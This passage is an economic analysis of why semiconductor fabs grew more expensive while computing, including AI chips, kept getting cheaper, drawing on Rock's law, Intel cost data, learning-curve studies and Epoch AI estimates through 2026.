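Hutcheson, whose firm had popularised the trend, became its best-known critic, arguing in part that it had stopped. Ross calculated in 2003 that Rock's law implied fabs costing $5 billion in the late 1990s and $10 billion by 2003. VLSI Research put the actual cost in 2003 at $2 billion, unchanged since the late 1990s.

The $2 billion figure is probably low for the leading edge. An October 2003 trade-press headline, reprinted by Kiel University, put the cost of a leading-edge fab at $4 billion, and in 2005 Intel announced Fab 32 in Arizona at $3 billion. Still, all three figures are well below $10 billion.

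However, the size of the error in Rock's law depends on the starting point. If we start with the average fab of 1971, eight doublings in 32 years give a cost of only $1 billion in 2003, which is less than fabs actually cost. If we start with Moore's $2 billion plants of 1995, the law gives $8 billion for 2003. Ross's comparison is therefore good evidence that costs began rising more slowly in the mid-1990s, but not that Rock's law overstates the long-run rise.

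Hutcheson also argues that the price of a fab means little without its capacity. VLSI Research put the average fab in 1999 at $1.27 billion for 20,000 wafer starts a month, or about $63,000 per monthly wafer start. It forecast $2.5 billion for 40,000 wafer starts a month in 2003, which is also about $63,000 each. The new wafers were also 300 mm across instead of 200 mm, so each had 2.25 times the area. Ross quotes Hutcheson as saying that tools had also sped up, from about 20 wafers an hour in the early 1990s to 40 or 50.

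Hutcheson made the argument again in *Semiconductor Wafer Fab Cost escalation a threat?* (2010), after someone at a chip conference predicted that fabs would soon cost $100 billion. He pointed to Toshiba's new flash memory plant, which cost $8.5 billion but could process 240,000 wafers a month. That comes to $3.5 billion per 100,000 monthly wafer starts, about what large memory fabs had cost for ten years. He added that depreciation per wafer (the cost of the plant spread over the wafers it makes) had been flat for 20 years, and that depreciation per unit of area had fallen.

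He blamed academics for perpetuating the myth. Accurate data is expensive, he argued, and peer reviewers judge a paper's ideas but rarely check the economic data it borrows, so a wrong figure gains authority each time another paper cites it. Hutcheson's firm sold such data, so he had an interest in making this argument, but the confusion over Moore's tool prices shows that such errors do happen.

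Only the first and last figures in his series support the claim that costs stayed flat. Capacity for one wafer start per month cost $32,500 in 1991 and $35,400 at Toshiba's plant in 2010, but about $69,000 in 1997. The 1991 figure is also for an average fab, while the 2010 figure is for a memory plant, and memory and logic wafers need different processing.

Hutcheson's forecasts were less accurate than his criticism. In 1995 he predicted that the price per transistor would stop falling between 2003 and 2005, ending Moore's law, but according to his firm's figures, it fell by a third between those two years. In 2010 he joked that, on the current trend, the sun would burn out before anyone built a $100 billion fab, unless someone chose to build one that big. The flat trend did not last. A $20 billion fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month costs $400,000 per monthly wafer start, 11 times as much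 as Toshiba's. Moore's leading-edge plants of 1995 are a fairer comparison for a modern logic fab. They cost about $92,000 per monthly start, which makes the increase a little over fourfold.

### Bigger fabs, costlier processing and inflation

We can use the same correction to divide the rise in fab cost into its causes. A fab costs more today because money is worth less, the plant processes more wafers, each wafer is larger, and each square centimetre of silicon costs more to process. These factors multiply, so it is easiest to express them as doublings, which can be added. For example, the number of wafers processed per month rose from 4,000 in 1971 to 50,000 in 2026, a 12.5-fold increase, or 3.6 doublings.

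| Cause of the rise | 1971–2026 | 1995–2026 | 2005–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| More wafers per month | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Larger wafers | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Costlier processing per square centimetre | 1.6 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| Total doublings (rounded) | 12.3 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

Over the whole period, bigger fabs, which process more and larger wafers, account for about 62% of the doublings in cost, inflation for 25%, and costlier processing for 13%. The average fab of 1971 could process about 180,000 square centimetres of silicon a month, and the fab of 2026 can process about 35 million, or 195 times as much. After inflation, each square centimetre of capacity costs about three times as much as it did in 1971.

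The middle column starts from Moore's plants, so it compares one leading-edge fab with another. Fab cost rose tenfold, but a square centimetre of capacity became about 12% cheaper after inflation. The move from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers caused this drop, because handling one larger wafer costs much less than handling 2.25 smaller ones with the same total area.

Wafers have not grown since then. As a result, costlier processing accounts for about 62% of the doublings since 2005, inflation for 27% and bigger fabs for only 11% (last column). This fits BCG's account that added layers require extra tools and floor space.

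The last column overstates the change because it starts from an average fab and ends with a leading-edge one. If a leading-edge fab with the same capacity cost $4 billion in 2005, costlier processing would account for 1.2 of the 2.3 doublings in cost, which is still more than half. The assumed capacity of the 2026 fab matters more. Costlier processing would contribute 2.5 doublings since 2005 if that capacity were 30,000 wafer starts a month instead of 50,000, but only 0.8 if it were 100,000.

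The rise in the cost of a fab from $4 million to $20 billion is therefore weak evidence for the strong version of the claim that fab costs must fall before technological growth can accelerate. Most of the rise comes from inflation and larger plants, neither of which makes a chip more expensive in real terms. The rise in processing costs since 2005 is more relevant because it makes each wafer more expensive, and denser or faster transistors have to offset that increase.

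## Why did computing get cheaper while fabs got dearer?

Computing got cheaper because the number of transistors a fab makes grew much faster than the cost of the fab. Two formulas connect the cost of the plant to the cost of a transistor:

cost per working transistor = cost per wafer / (chips per wafer × yield × transistors per chip)

cost per wafer = yearly depreciation / wafers per year + materials, labour and energy per wafer

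A more expensive fab raises depreciation, the part of the plant's price counted as a cost each year. The cost per transistor can still fall if the fab processes more wafers, fits more chips on each wafer, raises its yield (the share of chips that work) or puts more transistors on each chip.

In *Estimating IC Manufacturing Costs*, Gwennap (1993) applied the first formula to the processors of the day. A wafer of Intel's 486DX2 cost about $1,200 and held 181 chips, of which 54% worked, so each good chip cost $12 before testing and packaging. A wafer of the newer Pentium cost $1,500 and held 40 chips, of which only 9% worked, so each good one cost $417. The 486 had 1.2 million transistors and the Pentium 3.3 million, so a million working transistors cost about $10 in the old chip and $126 in the new one. The Pentium wafer cost only 25% more, and most of the gap in cost per transistor came from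 the chip's lower yield.

Gwennap expected smaller features and larger wafers to raise the number of working Pentiums per wafer from about four to 20–30. Even at 20, each Pentium would have become cheaper to make as long as the cost of a wafer rose less than fivefold.

### From a $1.5 billion fab to a $20 billion one

The consulting firm IBS estimated that a 3 nm fab with about 50,000 wafer starts a month costs around $20 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. These figures match the old fab in the earlier invented example, so the capital cost over five years is again about $6,700 per wafer.

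In *Minifabs lower barriers to 300mm* (Solid State Technology, 1999), David Lam, the founder of the toolmaker Lam Research, put the cost of a fab at about $1.5 billion. At the time, a high-volume fab processed 20,000–30,000 wafers a month, each 200 mm across. At 25,000 a month, it would process 1.5 million wafers in five years, at a capital cost of about $1,000 per wafer.

*Moore's Law* (Hutcheson, 2003) gives an industry average of 6.1 million transistors per square centimetre of silicon in 1999. This average already allows for defective chips, because it divides the transistors sold by all the silicon used. Intel's figures in *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) imply that density rose about 23-fold between the 130 nm and 14 nm nodes. The leading node in 1999 was 180 nm, one step before 130 nm, so another doubling brings the total gain to about 46-fold. The table uses this 14 nm density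 for the newer, 3 nm fab, which is deliberately too low.

| | 1999 fab | 3 nm fab | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the fab | $1.5 billion | $20 billion | ×13 |
| Wafer starts per month | 25,000 | 50,000 | ×2 |
| Capital cost per wafer | $1,000 | $6,667 | ×6.7 |
| Capital cost per square centimetre | $3.18 | $9.43 | ×3 |
| Working transistors per wafer | 1.9 billion | At least 198 billion | ×103 |
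| Capital cost per million transistors | 52 cents | At most 3.4 cents | ÷15 |

The fab cost 13 times as much, yet the capital cost of a transistor fell at least 15-fold, or about 30-fold after inflation. If each of the four nodes from 14 nm to 3 nm also cut transistor area by 38%, Intel's usual rate before 14 nm, the fall would be about 105-fold before inflation. Hutcheson's average includes many simple chips, so a leading-edge processor would have cost less per transistor in both years. That affects the cent figures in the last row, but not their ratio.

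Writing off the whole plant in five years is also a simplification. Chipmakers usually depreciate equipment over four or five years and buildings over 10 to 15, according to the engineering site EmbeddedRelated. If a quarter of the $20 billion paid for a building with a 15-year life, the capital cost would be about $5,600 per wafer in the first five years.

After that, the tools are paid for but still work. Gwennap put the cost of processing a 150 mm wafer with 0.8-micrometre features and three metal layers at about $1,300 in 1993. By October 1998 contract manufacturers were selling similar wafers for $522 on average, according to Dataquest's *Semiconductor Contract Manufacturing Services Worldwide* (1999). Some of that drop reflects a slump in the chip market, but old fabs can clearly sell wafers at prices too low to pay for a new fab.

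### Smaller features did most of the work

Jones (2015), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law*, calls shrinking features the largest and most consistent source of savings. If each new node halves a transistor's area and the cost of processing a given area stays the same, the cost per transistor also halves. That cost falls 21% a year with a new node every three years, as was usual until the mid-1990s, and 29% a year with one every two years.

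In practice, the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose. Intel published its own breakdown in 2015, with every figure set to 1 at the 130 nm node.

| Node | Year | Wafer cost per mm² | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2002 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 nm | 2004 | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 45 nm | 2008 | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
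| 32 nm | 2010 | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The cost of a transistor is the product of the two columns before it. Processing became two and a half times as expensive per square millimetre, but density rose 23-fold, so the cost of a transistor fell by 89%. (The 23-fold gain is calculated from the last area figure before rounding, which is closer to 0.044.)

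Flamm is wary of these numbers. The area shrank by exactly 38% at five nodes in a row, which looks more like a trend line than a set of measurements, and the costs probably leave out research and development. Still, the figures leave a wide margin for error. At a 38% shrink, the cost of processing a given area would have to rise by 61% per node to cancel the saving, and Intel's rose by 9–29%. Chip History's *Moore's Law 101* similarly calculates that when a node doubles density, processing can cost 40% more per unit of area and each transistor will still be 30% cheaper (1.4 / 2 = 0.7).

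For a long time smaller transistors were also faster, so the cost of computing fell even faster than the cost of transistors. By Jones's figures, going from 250 nm to 180 nm doubled the number of transistors in a given area and made each one switch about 1.4 times as fast, so the same area could do about 2.7 times as much work. These speed gains largely ended around 2004, when chips began to overheat at higher speeds.

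### Larger wafers, faster tools and better yield

Larger wafers also cut costs. Jones compared 200 mm and 300 mm wafers for an identical process. The cost per wafer rose from $1,203 to $1,936, but the cost per square centimetre fell by 28%, from $3.83 to $2.74. Most tools in his model process a large wafer as quickly as a small one and cost only 25% more. Lithography gains less, because the machine exposes the wafer patch by patch, and a larger wafer has more patches.

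Chipmakers used to get this saving every few years. They moved to a larger wafer six times between 1966 and 1998, but the next size, 450 mm, never reached production. Intel had expected 450 mm wafers to arrive with the 22 nm node and bring processing costs back down. Those costs kept climbing in the table above partly because the larger wafers never came.

Tools got faster and spent more of their time doing useful work. In 1995 the industry consortium Sematech found that the average tool delivered 30% of the good wafers it could have made, because of breakdowns, waiting, set-up and defects. By 2003 the figure had risen to 40%. A tool rated at 20 wafers an hour in the early 1990s would therefore have delivered about six good wafers an hour, while one rated at 45 in 2003 would have delivered about 18.

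Jones put the figure at 50% to over 70% by 2015. Such gains can make new plants unnecessary. In the late 1990s, Texas Instruments got as much extra output from its existing fabs as a new $1.5 billion fab would have provided, according to Solid State Technology (1999).

Yield rose from 20% in 1965 to 40% in 1980 and 85% in 2000, by Hutcheson's estimates, so a wafer with the same number of chips produced more than four times as many good ones. Gwennap's model shows why cleaner processing matters so much:

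yield = (1 + D × A / 3)^−3

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. With one defect per square centimetre, 42% of 1 cm² chips work but only 22% of 2 cm² chips. Halving the defect density raises the share of working 2 cm² chips to 42%. Cleaner fabs therefore let designers make bigger chips as well as cheaper ones.

Better yield also explains why rising processing costs did so little harm before 2000. Flamm cites an estimate that the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon rose by 5.5% a year between 1983 and 1998, or 2.2-fold in total. Meanwhile, yield rose from about 46% to 80%, if we interpolate between Hutcheson's figures. The cost per usable square centimetre therefore rose by less than 2% a year.

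Raising yields further would save little. According to Jones, mature yields are usually above 90%, and fabs reach them in about six months. Going from 90% to 100% would make a chip only 10% cheaper.

### What happens when the fab runs half empty

A fab's owner pays for the tools whether or not they run. If the $20 billion fab starts 25,000 wafers a month instead of 50,000, the capital cost per wafer doubles to $13,333, and the capital cost of a million transistors rises from 3.4 cents to 6.7 cents, which cancels the benefit of one doubling in transistor density.

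The total cost of a wafer rises less, because an idle tool uses no silicon or chemicals. In 1993 depreciation made up about a third of the cost of a wafer, process development and other overheads another third, and labour and materials the rest. Gwennap calculated that wafers from a fab running at 75% of capacity would cost about 20% more than those from a full one. With the same cost shares, wafers from a half-empty fab would cost 67% more.

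Fabs often ran well below capacity. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) cites trade-association figures that put utilisation between 43% and 78% from 1978 to 1992. Raising utilisation from 43% to 78% would cut fixed costs per wafer by 45%. But utilisation rises and falls with demand and can't exceed 100%, so it explains good and bad years much better than it explains a decades-long fall in the cost of computing.

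### Why large fabs are cheaper per wafer

Economies of scale are savings that come from producing more in a given period. One source in a fab is that it can't buy a fraction of a tool. Suppose a tool can process 20,000 wafers a month. A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month has to buy one and leave it idle half the time. A fab that starts 50,000 needs three, which are idle 17% of the time, and one that starts 100,000 can keep five fully busy. A fab uses hundreds of kinds of tool, so a large one wastes much less capacity than a small one.

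Smaller tools are only a partial answer. Lam pointed out that halving a tool's speed doesn't halve its floor space or price, because some parts are necessary at any size. He still thought that 300 mm "minifabs" might catch on, because 10,000 of the larger wafers would yield about as many chips as 24,000 of the old ones. More companies could also afford a smaller fab. Leading-edge chipmakers instead built fabs several times the size of a minifab.

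Labour accounted for 16% of costs in American 200 mm fabs but less than 10% in 300 mm fabs, according to a 2005 study that *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes.

Chip design also has economies of scale, but they depend on how many copies the designer sells, not on the size of the fab. In Gwennap's example, a $100 million design adds $2 to each chip if Intel sells 50 million, while a $50 million design adds $100 to each chip if only 500,000 are sold. Flamm cites estimates that designing an advanced chip cost less than $30 million at the 90 nm node and $270 million at 16/14 nm, so small producers have found it increasingly hard to use the newest processes.

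### Learning by doing

Costs also fall as a manufacturer gains experience. Economists call this learning by doing, and the graph of it is an experience curve, or learning curve. The usual formula is

unit cost = a × E^−b

where E is experience, normally measured as all the units produced so far, and a and b are constants. Each doubling of experience cuts the cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^−b, which is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 20%, the thousandth unit costs about 11% as much as the first.

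Economies of scale depend on a fab's current output, while learning builds up with every chip it has made. A fab that halves its output loses economies of scale at once but keeps what its engineers have learned. A huge new fab has the scale, but its engineers must still find out why its chips fail.

Chipmakers learn mostly by raising yield, the share of chips that work. According to Irwin and Klenow, as many as 90% of chips may be faulty when a product is new, and fewer than 10% once it is mature. That change alone cuts the cost of a working chip to a ninth. If cost fell by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, the same reduction would take nearly ten doublings, or about 900 times as many chips.

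For years the standard estimate of the learning rate was 28%. Irwin and Klenow traced it to a comparison of average prices with total output between 1964 and 1975 that did not control for anything else that might have lowered prices. They instead used quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 on 32 firms and seven generations of DRAM, the main memory chip in computers.

The firms' costs were secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices. They assumed that each firm chose its output to maximise profit, taking its rivals' output as given, which implies

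marginal cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8)

The 1.8 is the assumed elasticity of demand, so a 1% rise in price cuts sales by 1.8%. A firm with 18% of the market would therefore have a marginal cost 10% below the price. Marginal cost here is the cost of making one more chip, minus the future savings from the experience gained, because a firm may sell early chips at a loss to gain that experience.

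To find out who learned from whom, they defined a firm's experience as its own past output, plus a fraction of the output of other firms in its country, plus a fraction of the output of foreign firms. The main results were:

- The learning rate averaged 20%, and ranged from 10% to 27% across the types of chip.
- A firm learned about three times as much from one more chip of its own as from one more chip made by a rival.
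- Rivals abroad taught a firm as much as rivals at home, and Japanese firms learned no faster than others.
- Experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next. The effect was marginally significant in only two of the seven generations.

Irwin and Klenow had no data on research spending after production began, so they may have counted some paid engineering work as learning. The effects of scale and experience are also hard to separate, because the two usually grow together. Irwin and Klenow cite an earlier study by Gruber that found no significant learning in DRAMs after allowing for current output and the passage of time.

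More recent evidence gives a similar rate for foundries, the fabs that make chips for other companies. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, used confidential data from 2004 to 2019 to estimate a learning rate of about 22%, though they also had to infer costs from a model. They found strong learning across borders, perhaps because foundries in different countries share customers and suppliers. Unlike Irwin and Klenow, they found that experience with one technology lowered a foundry's costs in others.

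Goldberg and colleagues found that some experience carries over from one generation of chips to the next, so learning can contribute to the long decline in cost. Without that carry-over, learning would still make each generation cheaper during its own lifetime, but every new node would start again with poor yields. The long decline would then have to come from smaller features and larger wafers alone.

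### Dearer fabs did not stop the fall

According to VLSI Research, the cost of an average fab rose about 320-fold between 1971 and 1999, while the average price of a transistor fell about 2,600-fold. The strong version of the gating claim, that fab costs must fall before growth can accelerate, fits this history badly because computing got much cheaper even as fabs got more expensive.

Progress in chips not only continued but accelerated in the mid-1990s, when fabs cost more than ever. New nodes began to arrive every two years instead of every three, which Flamm estimates raised the yearly fall in the cost of a transistor from about 21% to almost 30%. There was also a feedback loop, since cheaper computers made it cheaper to design and model the next generation of chips. The rate of progress rose once and did not keep rising, so this was not hyperexponential growth, but it shows that progress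 in chips can speed up while fabs get more expensive.

Chip History's *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) argues that the economics behind rising fab costs made transistors cheaper. This is right to the extent that the money bought larger wafers, faster tools and finer features, but the higher price of a fab did not itself lower the cost of transistors. A fab with the same output at half the price would have halved the capital cost of each transistor.

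Cheaper fabs would make computing cheaper, but they aren't necessary for it. Computing also gets cheaper if a fab's output grows faster than its cost, though this has become harder to achieve. Wafers have stopped getting larger, yields are close to their maximum, and fabs waste much less tool time than they used to. So any further fall in the cost of a transistor has to come mostly from smaller features, which must save more than they add to the cost of each wafer.

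## Is computing still getting cheaper, and what drives the growth of AI computing power?

AI computing is still getting cheaper. The average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. But transistors have hardly become cheaper since about 2012, and the newest may cost more than the ones they replace. Most of the recent gain has come from chips that do more work with each transistor.

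### Has the cost of a transistor stopped falling?

The 2012 forecast in *Slowing Moore's Law* showed the cost per gate rising after the 28 nm node, and similar graphs soon circulated widely. In 2015 Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM told an industry conference that every such graph came from a single report by the consulting firm IBS. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, says the report used a model because chipmakers publish so little about their costs.

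Later evidence mostly supports the forecast. In 2014 Zvi Or-Bach, who runs a company developing an alternative to smaller transistors, argued that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at 28 nm. He had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Milind Shah of Google reached it too. In a 2023 course that Or-Bach quotes, Shah said that transistor cost scaling had "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that, by Shah's figures, the cost of 100 million gates had risen since 2012.

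Before the stall, each node cut the cost of a transistor by about 30%. TSMC went through six nodes to get from 28 nm to 3 nm (20, 16, 10, 7, 5 and 3 nm). At the old rate, a 3 nm transistor would cost 88% less than a 28 nm one.

By contrast, Intel's figures show the cost of a transistor falling by about 40% between 22 nm and 14 nm alone. Both accounts could be right, because Intel was describing its own manufacturing costs, while a company like Google pays a foundry's prices. A foundry can make transistors more cheaply and keep the saving as profit.

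Bajarin (2026) estimates in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at TSMC's 5 nm node and will cost about $11 at A16, the successor to its 2 nm node. He thinks the cost was roughly flat through 3 nm and started to rise at 2 nm. He is more confident in the direction than in the amounts, because he had to piece together wafer prices, yields and densities from many sources.

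Part of the reason is the cost of the plant. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafer starts a month costs $16 billion at 5 nm and $28–30 billion at 2 nm and A16. On that estimate, a $20 billion fab at 2 nm would start only about 34,000 wafers a month. In the last major transition, chipmakers could reuse 60–70% of their equipment, but much less of it suits the new transistor designs.

### Wafer prices at 3 nm and 2 nm

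TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices. Press reports have put them at around $20,000 for 3 nm and $30,000 for 2 nm, though large customers negotiate their own terms. TSMC has said that 2 nm fits about 15% more transistors into a given area. If both prices are right, each transistor costs about 30% more at 2 nm (1.5 / 1.15 ≈ 1.3).

TSMC's accounts also suggest that 2 nm wafers are expensive to make at first. In July 2026 the company expected the new node to lower its gross margin, the share of sales left after manufacturing costs, by 3–4 percentage points in the second half of the year. In the third quarter that margin was 66.4%, and 2 nm provided only 8% of wafer revenue, according to 张. To lower the average that much, the margin on 2 nm wafers must have been roughly 20–30%, compared with about 70% for everything else. New nodes are usually expensive at first and get cheaper with time.

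The node after that, A14, offers a modest gain in density. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) puts it at close to 20% over 2 nm, with 10–15% more speed at the same power. An A14 wafer could therefore cost about 20% more before its transistors became more expensive. Since those transistors are also faster, the wafer could cost 32–38% more before a given amount of calculation became more expensive. Intel's processing costs rose by 29% at 14 nm, and a similar rise in wafer cost at A14 would make transistors more expensive and calculation only slightly cheaper.

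### Why economists disagree about chip prices

Official statistics also seemed to show that chips had stopped getting cheaper. The US producer price index for microprocessors fell steeply until the early 2000s and then barely moved. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel's *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2018) attributes the apparent slowdown to the way the index works.

The index tracks the price of the same chip from month to month. That worked while Intel cut the price of old models whenever it released better ones, but from the mid-2000s Intel mostly kept their list prices unchanged. If a chip lists at $300 and a year later Intel sells one twice as fast for $300 without cutting the old one's price, the index shows no fall, even though a buyer now pays half as much for the same performance.

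Byrne, Oliner and Sichel instead used a hedonic index, which statistically estimates how price depends on performance and then tracks the price of a fixed level of performance. They used only the prices of newly released models, reasoning that list prices for older ones no longer matched what buyers paid. Their index fell by more than 40% a year between about 2009 and 2013, while the official index fell by less than 10% a year.

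Flamm argues that much of the slowdown in price declines was real. Clock speeds had stalled and new manufacturing nodes had begun to arrive late, which would make prices fall more slowly.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as better. A processor with twice as many cores scores much higher on some benchmarks, but many programs on a home computer can't use the extra cores. AI calculations split easily into parallel parts, so an AI chip can make much fuller use of extra arithmetic units. For AI, the optimistic measure is therefore closer to the performance buyers get.

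### How much performance a dollar buys

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grows 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36–66%), doubling about every 1.7 years. The estimate covers 24 chips and gives most weight to the ones that buyers spent most on. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

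These figures use the peak performance listed on specification sheets, which real programs rarely reach. Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the bit width of the numbers involved. A chip that does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as wide gets the same score, so the 49% leaves out most of the benefit of lower precision.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists better chip architecture, denser transistors and lower numerical precision as the main recent advances, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The specifications of two Nvidia chips allow a rough estimate. The P100 of 2016 had 15.3 billion transistors on 610 mm² of silicon. The GB300 of 2025 has 208 billion on two pieces of silicon totaling about 1,600 mm², and by Epoch AI's measure it performs about 200 times as well as the P100.

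| Source of the gain, P100 to GB300 | Multiple | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Process: more transistors per mm² | ×5.2 | 2.4 |
| Packaging: more silicon per chip | ×2.6 | 1.4 |
| Design and clock speed: more work per transistor | ×15 | 3.9 |
| Total performance (rounded) | ×200 | 7.6 |
| Lower precision, 16 bits to 4 (not in the total) | ×4 | 2 |

Clock speeds rose by half at most, so nearly all of the gain in the third row comes from design. Nvidia filled much of the chip with units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which leaves fewer transistors for fetching instructions and moving data. The gains from design and precision overlap slightly. For example, the GB300 has the same number of transistors and uses the same process as the slightly older GB200, but it does about a third more computation per dollar, mostly because Nvidia added capacity for 4-bit arithmetic.

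Adjusted for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, and its performance per dollar is 37 times as high, a gain of 5.2 doublings. More transistors per dollar account for 1.3 of those doublings, and more work per transistor accounts for the other 3.9. Even the 1.3 doublings are weak evidence that transistors became cheaper to make, because wafers are only a small part of the price of an AI chip.

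Newer nodes contributed even less after 2023. Nvidia's H100, the most popular AI chip of 2023, and its Blackwell chips all use versions of TSMC's 5 nm process. Some rival chips moved to newer nodes, but buyers spent most of their money on Nvidia's. The cost of AI computing therefore fell quickly for three years with little contribution from new nodes.

Packaging matters more than the table suggests. Lithography machines can only expose a limited area at once, so a larger chip must combine several pieces. TSMC already makes packages five times that area and is developing others nine and 14 times that area, according to 张. Putting more silicon and memory close together reduces the time arithmetic units spend waiting for data, a gain that peak figures don't measure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power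 grew 2.6-fold, and shorter waits for data may be part of the reason.

### Is any of this growth hyperexponential?

Epoch AI's quarterly data since 2023 cover only twelve quarters, too few to establish a trend in the growth rate. Growth was slower early in the period, so a curve fitted to the data would bend upwards, but the bend reflects a single change of chip generation.

Longer comparisons show no clear acceleration. From the P100 to the GB300, performance per dollar rose by an average of 49% a year over nine years, the same as the recent rate. Between the P100 and the H100, released in 2022, it rose 17-fold, or about 60% a year. Epoch AI also reports a slower trend, in which performance per dollar has doubled every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. The difference between 32% and 49% is not clear evidence of an acceleration, because the two series weight chips and treat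 precision differently.

According to Epoch AI, the amount of AI computing power that chipmakers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since. It estimates that the world's total stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate.

### How much of the price is profit

TSMC's gross margin rose from 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC, 2025) to 66.4% a year later, so its prices rose by about a fifth relative to its manufacturing costs. Chip designers earn even higher margins. Bajarin puts gross margins on AI graphics processors in the mid-70% range, somewhat below the 80–90% that the forum discussion cited.

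With margins this high, prices could fall a lot without any change in manufacturing. A GB300 sells for about $42,000, judging by Epoch AI's comparison with the P100. If Nvidia's gross margin on it is 75%, Nvidia spends $10,500 to make it. At Bajarin's $5.40 per billion transistors, about $1,100 of that pays for the main silicon. The remaining $9,400 covers memory, packaging, testing and everything else. TSMC's own cost for the silicon, at its average margin, would be about $370.

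| Assumption | Price of the chip | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Margins stay as they are | $42,000 | – |
| Nvidia's gross margin falls to 50% | $21,000 | 50% |
| TSMC's margin on the silicon also falls to 50% | $20,300 | 52% |
| Both sell at manufacturing cost | $9,800 | 77% |

The last row is a floor that neither company could sustain for long, because gross profit also pays for research and new fabs. TSMC's 2026 capital spending is around 35% of its revenue for the year. Halving the price is more plausible if competition between designers increases.

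Companies that design their own chips already avoid much of the markup. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, so the advantage would be smaller at the price an outside buyer would pay.

Lower margins could make computing cheaper only once. At the current rate of improvement, halving prices would equal 1.7 years of progress, and selling at cost would equal less than four years. Rising margins can also hide progress in manufacturing, as TSMC's recently did.

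### Memory became more expensive in 2026

The most expensive part of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. In December 2025, a Micron executive called the gap between supply and demand the largest in his 25 years in the industry. The shortage also raised prices for phones, cars and game consoles, whose makers buy memory from the same companies. In July and October 2026, TSMC warned that expensive components were hurting demand for consumer devices.

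Memory stacks are hard to make because a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of 12 layers had a 98% chance of being attached correctly, only 78% of stacks would work. But a shortage can raise the price of memory even when the cost of making it stays the same. If memory accounts for half of Nvidia's $10,500 cost per chip, a 50% increase in memory prices would add about $2,600. Nvidia would then have to let its gross margin fall from 75% to 69% or raise the chip's price by 25% to maintain it. The higher price would cancel roughly half a year of progress in performance per dollar.

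Relief may be slow. Bajarin reports that customers have already claimed nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers can supply into 2028.

### Why AI computing power grew while fabs got more expensive

The same breakdown of a GB300's price shows why expensive fabs have done so little to hold back AI. If depreciation makes up half of TSMC's $370 cost for the silicon, doubling the cost of the fab would add $185, or 0.4% of the chip's price. Even if TSMC and Nvidia both raised their prices to keep their percentage margins, the chip would cost only about 5% more. Memory fabs have become more expensive too, so the full effect would be larger, but still small compared with a yearly gain of 49%.

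Epoch AI's quarterly data makes it possible to separate spending from performance per dollar.

| Quarter | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Computing power sold (first quarter of 2023 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | $3.8 billion | 0.92 | 1 |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | $15.5 billion | 0.89 | 4 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $38.5 billion | 1.29 | 14 |
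| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $60.1 billion | 2.32 | 40 |

Higher spending drove all of the 2023 surge, since a dollar bought slightly less performance at the end of the year than at the start. Spending then grew 2.5-fold in 2024 and 1.6-fold in 2025, and better chips offset part of the slowdown. The computing power in the last column grows a little faster than in Epoch AI's headline series, which converts every chip into the equivalent number of H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that this conversion uses 8-bit operations, so it doesn't count the GB300's extra 4-bit capacity.

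Over 2024 and 2025 as a whole, spending grew about 1.7-fold a year. Combined with 1.49-fold growth in performance per dollar, that gives the 2.5-fold growth in computing power. Spending therefore accounts for a little under three-fifths of the growth.

In an older series, spending accounts for more of the growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published in 2025, covers more than 500 systems built for AI. According to Epoch AI's summary, the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months (2.5-fold a year) and their cost doubled every 13 months (1.9-fold a year). Performance per dollar therefore rose by about 30% a year. Performance per chip rose about 1.6-fold a year, so the number of chips must have grown about 1.6-fold as well.

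### A larger share of the wafers

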